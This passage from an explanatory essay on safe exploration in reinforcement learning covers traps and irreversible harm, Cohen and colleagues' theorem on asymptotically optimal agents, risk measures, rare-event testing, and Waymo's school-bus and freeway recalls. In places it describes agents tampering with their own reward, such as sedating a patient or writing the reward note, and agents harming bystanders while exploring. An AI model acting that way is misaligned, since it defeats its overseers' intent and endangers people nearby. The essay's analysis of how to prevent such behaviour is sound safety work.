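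Assistance games partly solve this problem. The robot's reward depends on the true value of θ, which represents the person's wishes and is fixed from the start, regardless of what the person says. A robot would gain nothing by sedating a patient to stop the complaints, because its model would account for the fact that sedated patients don't complain. This works if the robot accurately models how people express their wishes and if those wishes are fixed. A robot that mistook silence for contentment would have an incentive to sedate the patient. If treatment changes what patients want, there may be no single θ to discover.

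Designers can also finish teaching the agent its rules before it starts to earn rewards. The agent that Balakrishnan and colleagues describe learns from a teacher in a separate first phase, so it can't gain reward by steering the lessons. But it receives no feedback about the rules afterwards, so any mistake in the lessons remains.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual objective. If designers tell an agent to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, the agent has an incentive to write the note itself. Designers could instead tell it to maximize the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the person would otherwise have written. In Armstrong and colleagues' grid, the counterfactual agent took the doctor's stethoscope when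 both parents would have said "doctor", and went straight to the money when the mother would have said "banker".

The proposal requires designers to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. It also conflicts with the wish to correct a system while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while it operates will almost certainly be riggable. They leave open whether a compromise could be almost impossible to rig and still easy for people to change.

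## Harm that cannot be undone

Some of the harm an agent does while learning is permanent. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts chatbots with software agents that can operate other programs. A user can notice a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it, but an agent may already have acted on the same error and made a change that nobody can reverse. An early mistake of this kind also limits what the agent can correct later.

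### Ergodicity and traps

An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, explain that in such an environment the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Many real environments are not ergodic. Skiers, for example, avoid valleys that have no lift because they might not be able to get back out.

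A trap is a situation from which no later action can lead an agent back to good outcomes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines it as a situation in which the agent's regret grows in proportion to time, however well the agent acts after entering it.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. A safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. A direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90, but it passes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. Even with that risk, the direct route earns an average of about 89 points on the first trip, more than the safe route. But a robot that always took the direct route would complete only 99 deliveries on average before being destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points,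 while the safe route's total would keep growing with each trip. If 23 or more trips are planned, the safe route has the higher expected total.

Baumann and colleagues also use "ergodic" to describe rewards whose average over one very long run equals their average over many separate runs. On the direct route, the average across many robots' first trips is 89 points, but any one robot's long-run average is zero because someone eventually destroys it.

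This robot can plan around the danger because it has the odds. An exploring agent usually doesn't.

### How learning guarantees leave out the danger

Theorists generally say that an agent can learn a class of environments if its average regret per step is guaranteed to shrink towards zero. According to *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026), an agent that is never reset can achieve this only under extra assumptions, such as that every state is reachable from every other. The paper cites a classic result that regret over T steps must, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to √(DSAT), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D, the diameter, is the time the agent needs to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. If the environment contains a trap that the agent cannot leave, D is infinite, and a guarantee that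 depends on D no longer limits regret.

A slightly looser assumption, called weak communication, also allows states that the agent will eventually leave for good, whatever it does. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) describes it as one of the most general settings in which researchers have found positive results, and gives a simple example where the assumption fails and no policy can learn to do well.

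Researchers also avoid the problem by resetting the agent at the end of each episode, or by judging it only on how well it acts from wherever it has ended up. Neither approach treats a trap as fatal. Kosoy points out that algorithms with these guarantees, if they cover a general enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. The guarantees therefore assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes are acceptable. That is reasonable in a simulator, which an engineer can restart, but not in treating patients, because a mistake can harm them permanently.

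Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming ergodicity is riskier than making an ordinary simplification, such as assuming that measurement errors follow a bell curve. They note that an algorithm designed for the wrong kind of noise often does only slightly worse than expected, whereas one designed for an ergodic environment may fail catastrophically, because the assumption leaves out the possibility of catastrophic failure.

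### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent cannot tell them apart beforehand. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

No algorithm can solve the problem of harm that cannot be undone. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues this with two environments that differ only in which action leads where. An agent that picks the left action has no regret in one environment and a regret of m after m steps in the other. Picking the right action reverses these results, and tossing a coin gives an expected regret of m/2 in both. The agent learns which environment it is in too late to use the knowledge.

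The problem is more realistic with a third action that gives a reward of 0.6 per step and leaves the other two available. A cautious agent can take this action forever. If the other two actions are equally likely to be the good one, trying either has an expected reward of 0.5 per step, so the cautious action is better. But an agent that always takes it never finds Heaven, and its reward stays 0.4 per step below the maximum of 1.

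### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues asked what happens to an agent that is guaranteed to close every such gap. In their setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is the average reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1.

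Here h is everything that has happened so far, V(h) is the value of the agent's policy from that point, and V\*(h) is the value of the best policy from the same point.

An agent can fall into a trap and still meet this standard. An agent in Hell gets no reward, but no other policy could get any from there either, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. The agent that settles for 0.6 does not count as optimal, because another policy could get more from its position.

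The theorem also depends on the "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action in the agent's actual environment has a value approaching 1. Medicine would normally satisfy it. For example, if the reward is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, and the best treatment works in 80% of cases, the value cannot exceed 0.8.

Under these conditions, Cohen and colleagues proved that for any event whatever, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible as long as the agent keeps meeting some recognizable kind of situation in which a plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The proof goes roughly as follows:

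1. Take any plan and any kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out the plan there only a finite number of times, say nine, and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until someone carries out the plan a tenth time. From then on, it pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes the tenth attempt, so it can't tell the two environments apart and acts the same way in both. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays clearly below 1. In the second environment, however, a tenth attempt would be worth 1, so the gap never closes.
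4. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers the second environment too. The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often.
5. If each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε, the chance that n attempts all fail to cause it is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

Step 3 works directly for single-action plans, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to longer plans one action at a time. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose gap closes only on average over time.

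A small risk becomes a near certainty if the agent takes it often enough. An agent that takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster has a 90% chance of getting through 100 attempts without one. The chance falls to 50% after 693 attempts and 0.7% after 5,000. If 5,000 robots each take the risk once, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is also 0.7%.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes, and an agent can explore less and less often while still exploring infinitely many times. If it took the risk with probability 1/t at step t, it would do so only about 14 times in the first million steps, and it would need a number of steps more than 2,000 digits long to reach 5,000 attempts. An agent that took the same risk in one step out of a hundred would get there in 500,000 steps. The theorem shows that the guarantee is incompatible with lasting safety, but the chance of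 a disaster within a product's lifetime depends on how often the agent explores.

### What the theorem means for people nearby

Cohen and colleagues were considering the agent's own destruction. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself, because a capable agent in the real world can nearly always find a way to do so. They remark that staff at mental hospitals know even a pen can give a person that ability.

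But the theorem holds for any event, including the agent killing a bystander. For that to happen, the agent only has to keep meeting people in situations where some plan might kill them, even if it has no wish to kill anyone. It has a reason to try such a plan because it can't rule out that the next attempt will bring maximum reward forever.

Harm to people should be inaccessible to the agent. A locked barrier keeps a robot arm from hitting visitors without incapacitating it. The theorem therefore gives designers a reason to put dangerous actions out of the agent's reach instead of waiting for it to learn not to take them. This is easier in a factory than on a public road, where the agent has to work among the people it could harm.

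### Whether anyone needs so strong a guarantee

The most natural objection is that no sensible designer would ask for optimality in every computable environment. These include worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow or where the thousandth collision with a pedestrian brings an enormous reward. In the LessWrong discussion *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a commenter argued that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen agreed about the laws of physics, but replied that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent must still either give up knowledge or risk destruction.

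Cohen and colleagues illustrate that choice with a childhood memory. One of them used to wonder whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful. He never tried it, so he did not meet the standard of asymptotic optimality.

This is a sound objection to the guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues would accept it, since they think designers shouldn't want asymptotic optimality. But giving up the guarantee doesn't make exploration safe. Even in the Heaven or Hell problem, which has only two possible environments, no agent can reliably do well in both.

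Exploration is safer when an agent can tell dangerous actions from merely unfamiliar ones. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah gave the example of trying a new food, where he may not know how much he will like it but is confident that it won't poison him. An agent with a good model of its environment could explore where it is unsure of the reward but confident that nothing permanent will go wrong. This seems right, and careful people do much the same. But an agent can't get all of that confidence from its own trials, because it would have to eat some poisonous food to learn which foods are poisonous. Kosoy concludes that traps make prior knowledge necessary, though people already have that knowledge for any task they can do. The difficulty is getting it into the machine, which is why both Kosoy and Cohen and colleagues turn to agents that consult a mentor.

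### Bayesian agents that explore less

Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why the paper didn't recommend Bayesian agents, which maximize the reward they expect given their beliefs. These agents explore only when they expect it to increase their reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to them in general.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second action will never give a reward and a 25% belief that it gives one from the beginning. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the action will never give a reward rises to 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent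 never tries the action again and won't find out if it starts giving rewards at step 1,000.

Giving up is reasonable in this example and would have kept the agent out of many traps. But a Bayesian agent's caution depends entirely on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. In the discussion, Cohen replied to Wei Dai that almost any policy is optimal under some prior. With a prior that makes Heaven likely enough, the agent would go through the untried door.

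An agent can also explore too little. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" for any rule of behavior that a computer can follow. The prior gives the agent a 99% belief that breaking the rule even once will lead to zero reward forever. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, breaking the rule is then worth less than 0.01, so the agent obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Because it never breaks the rule, it never sees evidence against its belief. The rule itself could be harmful, such as giving every patient an obsolete drug, so avoiding the unknown doesn't necessarily protect anyone.

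As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says, extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can relieve this problem. But the version of Thompson sampling that works in general environments is asymptotically optimal on average, so the weaker form of the theorem applies to it and the danger of irreversible harm returns.

### Exploring only where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a more direct remedy, which is to let the agent explore only as long as it can probably get back. The agent starts from a home state and may be recalled at a random time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

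P(the agent gets home after a recall at time T) ≥ δ.

The probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. With δ = 0.98, a robot helicopter would have at least a 98% chance of landing safely whenever its operators ended the experiment.

The same return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible, because knowing that a way back exists doesn't help if the agent doesn't know which way it is. The agent also can't simply average over the possibilities. Suppose a gate behind the agent either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that kept pushing would be sure to get out eventually, when it actually has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

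This condition is very hard to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Their proof encodes 3SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science, as a route home with many stages. Each stage has three gates, and each gate is open or shut depending on an unknown yes-or-no fact. Several gates can depend on the same fact, and one may need it to be true while another needs it to be false. The agent has a chance of getting home only if some combination of true and false answers opens at least one gate at every stage. With 50 facts, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

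They therefore replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. The method subtracts a penalty for each move with an uncertain result, then finds the best way home and the best exploration policy that keeps that route available. Any policy that passes is δ-safe, but the method also rejects some safe policies. In one small test, the real chance of being stranded was 20%, but the method counted it as 40%.

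One safe exploration experiment used a map of two square kilometers of Mars. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get trapped in a crater.

| Required chance of being able to return | Uncertainty about the terrain removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
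| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The second column gives the fall in the entropy of the rover's beliefs about the height of the ground. The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some restriction therefore helped the rover learn, but the loosest of the three limits allowed the most learning. The test used only one stretch of terrain, so it can't show how often a rover on the 70% setting would be lost.

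A guarantee of 100% was impossible on this map, and 98% is a low standard where lives are at stake. If each of 100 missions had a 98% chance of return, the chance that all of them returned would be only 13%. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later offered similar guarantees with less computation, for environments without randomness where the agent starts in places known to be safe.

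### When only the machine can recover

A rule that an agent must be able to return to an earlier state protects only what the agent's description of the world includes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) observes that this description often covers only the features relevant to the agent's task. For a delivery robot, these might be its position, battery charge and parcels it is carrying.

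Suppose the 1% risk in the crowd is that the robot knocks someone down, rather than that someone destroys it. The robot can still drive back to its depot and recharge. Its state description doesn't include the person it knocked down, so it counts as having returned to its starting state, and the direct route passes Moldovan and Abbeel's test with a safety level of 100%. The robot's earnings are also no longer capped. Over 1,000 trips, it knocks down about ten people and earns 10,000 points more than it would on the safe route.

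The simple multi-armed bandit model of a clinical trial has only one state, in which a new patient arrives and the agent chooses a drug. The agent returns to that state for the next patient even if the last one died. The trial is therefore ergodic and has no traps in the mathematical sense, even though a patient's death cannot be undone.

Designers can add people to the description, so that a death counts as an irreversible change. This covers the harms that designers think of and the machine can detect. But a strict rule that every change must be reversible would then also forbid good permanent changes. It would stop a robot surgeon from removing a tumor, for example, because the tumor can't be put back. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* makes a similar criticism of methods that penalize any departure from a baseline state, because they may penalize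 every side effect regardless of what people prefer. Designers therefore have to decide which permanent changes count as harm, so they again face the difficulty of writing a complete objective.

Harm can also be serious without being permanent. Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to childhood, when parents try to keep the world nearly ergodic for their children, so that a broken arm is acceptable but a broken neck is not. A child who breaks an arm at least learns from it. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's arm, however, the robot learns from the pedestrian's injury. A rule that forbids only irreversible harm would allow this, because the arm will probably heal.

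## Rare catastrophes that the training data hardly contain

An agent that learns only from its own experience can't learn about a harm it has never encountered. The worst accidents are usually the rarest, so an agent can train for a long time and perform well without ever encountering one.

### How little a disaster changes the average

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut over a railway line, and on average one such trip in 100,000 ends in disaster. The chance that 10,000 training trips using the shortcut include no disaster is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%.

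If a disaster costs 10,000 units and happens on one trip in 100,000, it raises the shortcut's true average cost by 0.1 units per trip. No training run of 10,000 trips can produce that figure. In nine runs out of ten, the measured cost of disasters is zero. Nearly all the other runs contain exactly one disaster, which makes the measured cost 1 unit per trip, ten times too high.

The shortcut also saves 0.05 units of time per trip. It is a bad choice because the expected loss from disasters is twice that saving, but in 90% of training runs the robot has no evidence of them. Ordinary variation can hide a difference this small anyway. If the other losses on a trip have a standard deviation of 10 units, the average over 10,000 trips has a standard error of 0.1, which is as large as the expected loss from disasters.

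A company that then ran its robots over the shortcut a million times should expect ten disasters, and would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having none. Raising the penalty or limiting measured harm would not help, because most training runs would contain no disaster to penalize or measure.

### What a clean record can establish

Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much safety a clean record demonstrates. After n trials without an event, they can be 95% confident that its probability in each trial is below about 3/n. If that probability is p, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

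Ten thousand harmless trips thus rule out only risks above about 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the shortcut's actual risk. To rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000, the robot would have to complete 300,000 trips without a disaster. A robot with a risk of exactly 1 in 100,000 would have only a 5% chance of completing them all safely, and one ten times safer would have a 74% chance.

The rule assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions. A learning agent breaks this assumption whenever it changes its policy. If the change is large enough, the count of trials has to restart from zero.

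Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, that would take about 12.5 years.

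Real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure a death rate of this size to within 20%. This requires observing about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars would have to drive even further to produce the same number of deaths. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

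At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to the 275 million required by the first of the two targets. At its stated pace of more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in July. But the target requires driving that distance without a death, and Waymo's published crash rates combine deaths with serious injuries.

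There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers do. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes per million miles that caused a serious injury or death, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and the expected number was nine, the difference would still be very large. The comparison comes from the company, and the human figure leaves out freeways. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study covering about 50 million miles also found fewer crashes, 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

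Deaths remain hard to assess. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over the distance Waymo had covered, too few for a precise comparison. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need another 41 years to reach 8.8 billion miles, although a growing fleet would get there sooner.

Waymo gathered this evidence by driving among the public, so it doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock, who were writing about proving safety before release. By these figures, people near the cars were safer on average than they would have been near human drivers. The test therefore looks worthwhile in hindsight, but nobody could have shown that from driving data alone when the test began.

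### Forgetting a danger

Once an agent learns to avoid a danger, it stops collecting examples of it, and later training may erase what it learned. Lipton and colleagues studied this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016).

A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each action. It typically learns from a store of the agent's recent experience. If the store holds the last million steps and the agent goes a million steps without an accident, the store no longer contains any accidents. The network keeps adjusting its weights to fit the safe experience, and because the same weights produce its estimates for dangerous situations, those estimates drift. If they drift high enough, the agent returns to the danger. An agent that kept a separate table entry for each situation wouldn't have this problem, because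 it would change an entry only after visiting that situation.

The Adventure Seeker experiment put an agent on a hill that rises to the right. Its position is a number between 0 and 1, and each action moves it 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise. At every step it receives a reward equal to its position, so it earns more near the top. If it goes past either end, it falls off and the episode ends.

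The solution is simply to move right until close to the edge, then move left. The network soon learned to do this. With further training, however, it began to move right everywhere, including at the edge, and the agent fell off. The network had correctly learned from safe experience that being further right brings more reward. It also still failed occasionally, despite long training, on another standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart.

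To prevent this, Lipton and colleagues added a second network that predicts danger. Whenever a catastrophe happened, the algorithm put the last few states before it into a permanent store of dangerous states, and it kept safe states in another. The second network trained on equal numbers from both, so dangerous examples never became rare in its training. The first network then learned from the target

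r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next state s′. The term F(s′) is the second network's estimate of the chance that a catastrophe is close, and λ is the weight given to that estimate. Agents trained this way solved both problems and did better on several Atari games.

This method helps the agent remember dangers it has already learned about, but it can't teach the agent about them in the first place. In nine out of ten training runs over the railway line, the store of dangerous states would stay empty. When training takes place among people, every example it adds to the store comes from an accident that happened to someone. The method is most attractive when engineers can fill the store from a simulator or old accident records.

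### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Designers can also change how an agent evaluates the risks it does know about. An ordinary agent minimizes average cost, which lets many slightly cheaper trips make up for one disaster. A risk measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the worst outcomes. If α is the fraction of outcomes that counts as the worst, CVaR is the average cost within that fraction. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to calculate it:

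CVaR_α(Z) = min over c of { c + E[max(Z − c, 0)] / α },

where Z is the cost and c is a threshold. The best threshold separates the worst outcomes from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed it.

For example, suppose a safe route always costs 5 units and a shortcut costs 4, plus 10,000 if there is a disaster. The probability of a disaster is again 1 in 100,000. The best threshold for the shortcut is 4, so its CVaR is 4 + 0.1/α.

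| Outcomes included in the average | Cost of the safe route | Cost of the shortcut | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 4.1 | Shortcut |
| Worst 10% | 5 | 5 | Equal |
| Worst 1% | 5 | 14 | Safe |
| Worst 0.1% | 5 | 104 | Safe |
| Worst 0.001% | 5 | 10,004 | Safe |

An agent that minimized average cost would take the shortcut, but one that minimized the average cost of the worst 1% of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), would not. Unlike a limit on the probability of harm, CVaR also depends on how bad each disaster is.

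But someone has to choose α, and at 50% the shortcut would still have the lower CVaR, at 4.2. The bigger problem is that the agent has to estimate the worst outcomes from the same training data, so CVaR can make it more careful only about dangers that appear in those data. In a run without a disaster, the shortcut's estimated cost is 4 in every row of the table, and the agent takes it at every setting. With 10,000 trips and α at 1%, the estimate also depends on only the worst 100 trips, so a single disaster would raise it to 104, when the correct value is 14.

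### Making rare events common

Engineers can make up for missing data by using a simulator to produce a rare event far more often than it really happens. In this method, called importance sampling, they correct for the inflated frequency by weighting each simulated failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the real probability of situation x and q(x) is its probability in the simulator.

For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van on 1 trip in 10,000, and a car might hit the pedestrian in 1 in 10 of these encounters. The true risk is 1 in 100,000 per trip. If engineers simulated 10,000 ordinary trips, they would expect 0.1 collisions. If they had a pedestrian step out on half of the trips, they would expect 500. They would then weight each collision by the encounter's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated risk is 500 × 0.0002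 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

This estimate has a typical error of about 4%. Ordinary simulation would need about 53 million trips to be as accurate. The same correction can be used in training as well as testing. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) developed algorithms that learn the value of a policy from a simulator with artificially frequent disasters, and proved that the algorithms converge.

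The estimate depends on how often engineers assume the event happens in reality. If they assume that pedestrians step out on 1 trip in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, however many trips the computer simulates. The estimate also omits any danger missing from the simulator, such as a child on a sled.

Engineers also have to know which situations to make more common. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed a way to search for them in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Since a well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, they used the failures of weaker versions of it:

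1. Record the starting conditions under which the agent failed earlier in its training, when it failed more often.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions.
3. Use the network to pick out new conditions in which the finished agent seems likely to fail, and test it there.
4. To estimate the overall failure rate, test risky conditions more often and weight the results by importance sampling.

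On a simulated humanoid and a simulated car, ordinary random testing could miss failures entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computing power as training. The search found failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days.

The search works to the extent that a strong agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its weaker predecessors. If late training introduces a new fault, the network may rate the situations that trigger it as safe. The search also covers only the conditions that the simulator can vary. When it finds no failures, engineers can't apply the rule of three to the number of tests, because they didn't choose the tests at random. If it finds a failure and they retrain the agent to remove it, they need to search again because the agent has changed.

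In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used records of ordinary driving to model how other vehicles behave. They then trained simulated vehicles to perform dangerous maneuvers, such as cutting in front of the car being tested, when these were most likely to expose a weakness. Almost all driving is uneventful and gives a learning algorithm very little information about what causes a crash, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together.

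A real automated car drove on a highway track and an urban track while a computer fed it simulated traffic. The car could "crash" into the simulated vehicles without endangering anyone in its path. Weighting the results corrected for how often the simulated traffic misbehaved. The method made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. That speedup would reduce 8.8 billion miles of testing to between 88,000 and 8.8 million miles.

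This is the most impressive of these results, and it largely answers Kalra and Paddock for ordinary collisions. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, but they are unbiased only relative to their model of traffic. A model that includes lane changes and braking can produce many dangerous combinations of the two, but running it 100,000 times faster won't produce a police officer directing traffic by hand if the model doesn't include one. All these methods find only failures that the simulator or the search can represent, so a good result is evidence about known kinds of danger.

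### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began to drive on while buses were still showing these signals. The episode shows how hard it can be to find and remove an uncommon fault, although the cars were not exploring in the technical sense.

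The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street on September 22 and stopped beside a school bus. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA had only this one incident on file, but it thought others were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

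The Austin school district in Texas documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would keep its cars off the road while students were being picked up and dropped off, as the district had requested.

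Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to stop cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and would then make the car move on.

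This explanation attributes the fault to a change in one of two parts of the software that had worked acceptably together, rather than to a shortage of school buses in Waymo's training data. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles offered little protection because older software had driven them. A search based on the failures of earlier versions might have missed the fault for the same reason.

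Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behavior between September 25 and November 14. At two million miles a week, that is about one for every 1.2 million miles. If citations were the only way to notice the fault, a test drive would have needed about 3.6 million miles to have a 95% chance of producing one. There were more incidents than citations, so a shorter drive might have been enough, but it would still have been very long. Engineers who suspected the fault could have checked for it far more easily by parking a school bus on a test track, so the difficulty with this kind of rare fault is thinking of the right test.

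Waymo identified the problem in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. After the update, the cars no longer prioritized staying out of a bus's way over remaining stopped. Waymo filed a recall on December 10 and reported no collisions related to the fault.

By late January, Austin had documented 23 violations, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of them. On January 12, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

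In this case the software had stopped the car and asked for help, but the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes made a mistake. Because the same violation can have more than one cause, it could happen again even if engineers completely removed the fault described in the recall. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Austin has reported thousands of such violations in a school year, and officials attribute the vast majority to human drivers, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Those totals don't show whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than people, since people make far more trips.

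On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. In its filing, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix, but it kept the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March.

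Neither statement settles whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. The inquiry came nearly a year later, after about 40 weeks outside the summer holidays. If NHTSA's count covers all of that time, the rate of incidents could have fallen by three-quarters after the fix, and most incidents would still have happened after it. Waymo's reply is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools were closed for part of the period since March and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it, and how often they drove past them.

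Waymo has had similar trouble on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 cars because they might enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's recall notice. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a software update, which it started installing on June 16, and began returning to freeways on June 25. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide.

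For now, that withdrawal is also the remedy in Waymo's second freeway recall, which covers 4,488 cars. Keeping the cars off freeways protects construction crews there even if nobody knows every way a closed lane can look. But passengers have to take slower routes, and Waymo can't learn from driving on freeways.

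## Exploring only within limits known to be safe

Some exploration methods limit every choice an agent makes to a safe set, the actions or states it has reason to believe are harmless, much as Waymo kept its cars off freeways. They expand the set as results come in. These methods aim to prevent all harm, even early in learning, whereas the Lagrangian method raises the penalty for harm only after harm has happened.

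### Working out which doses are safe

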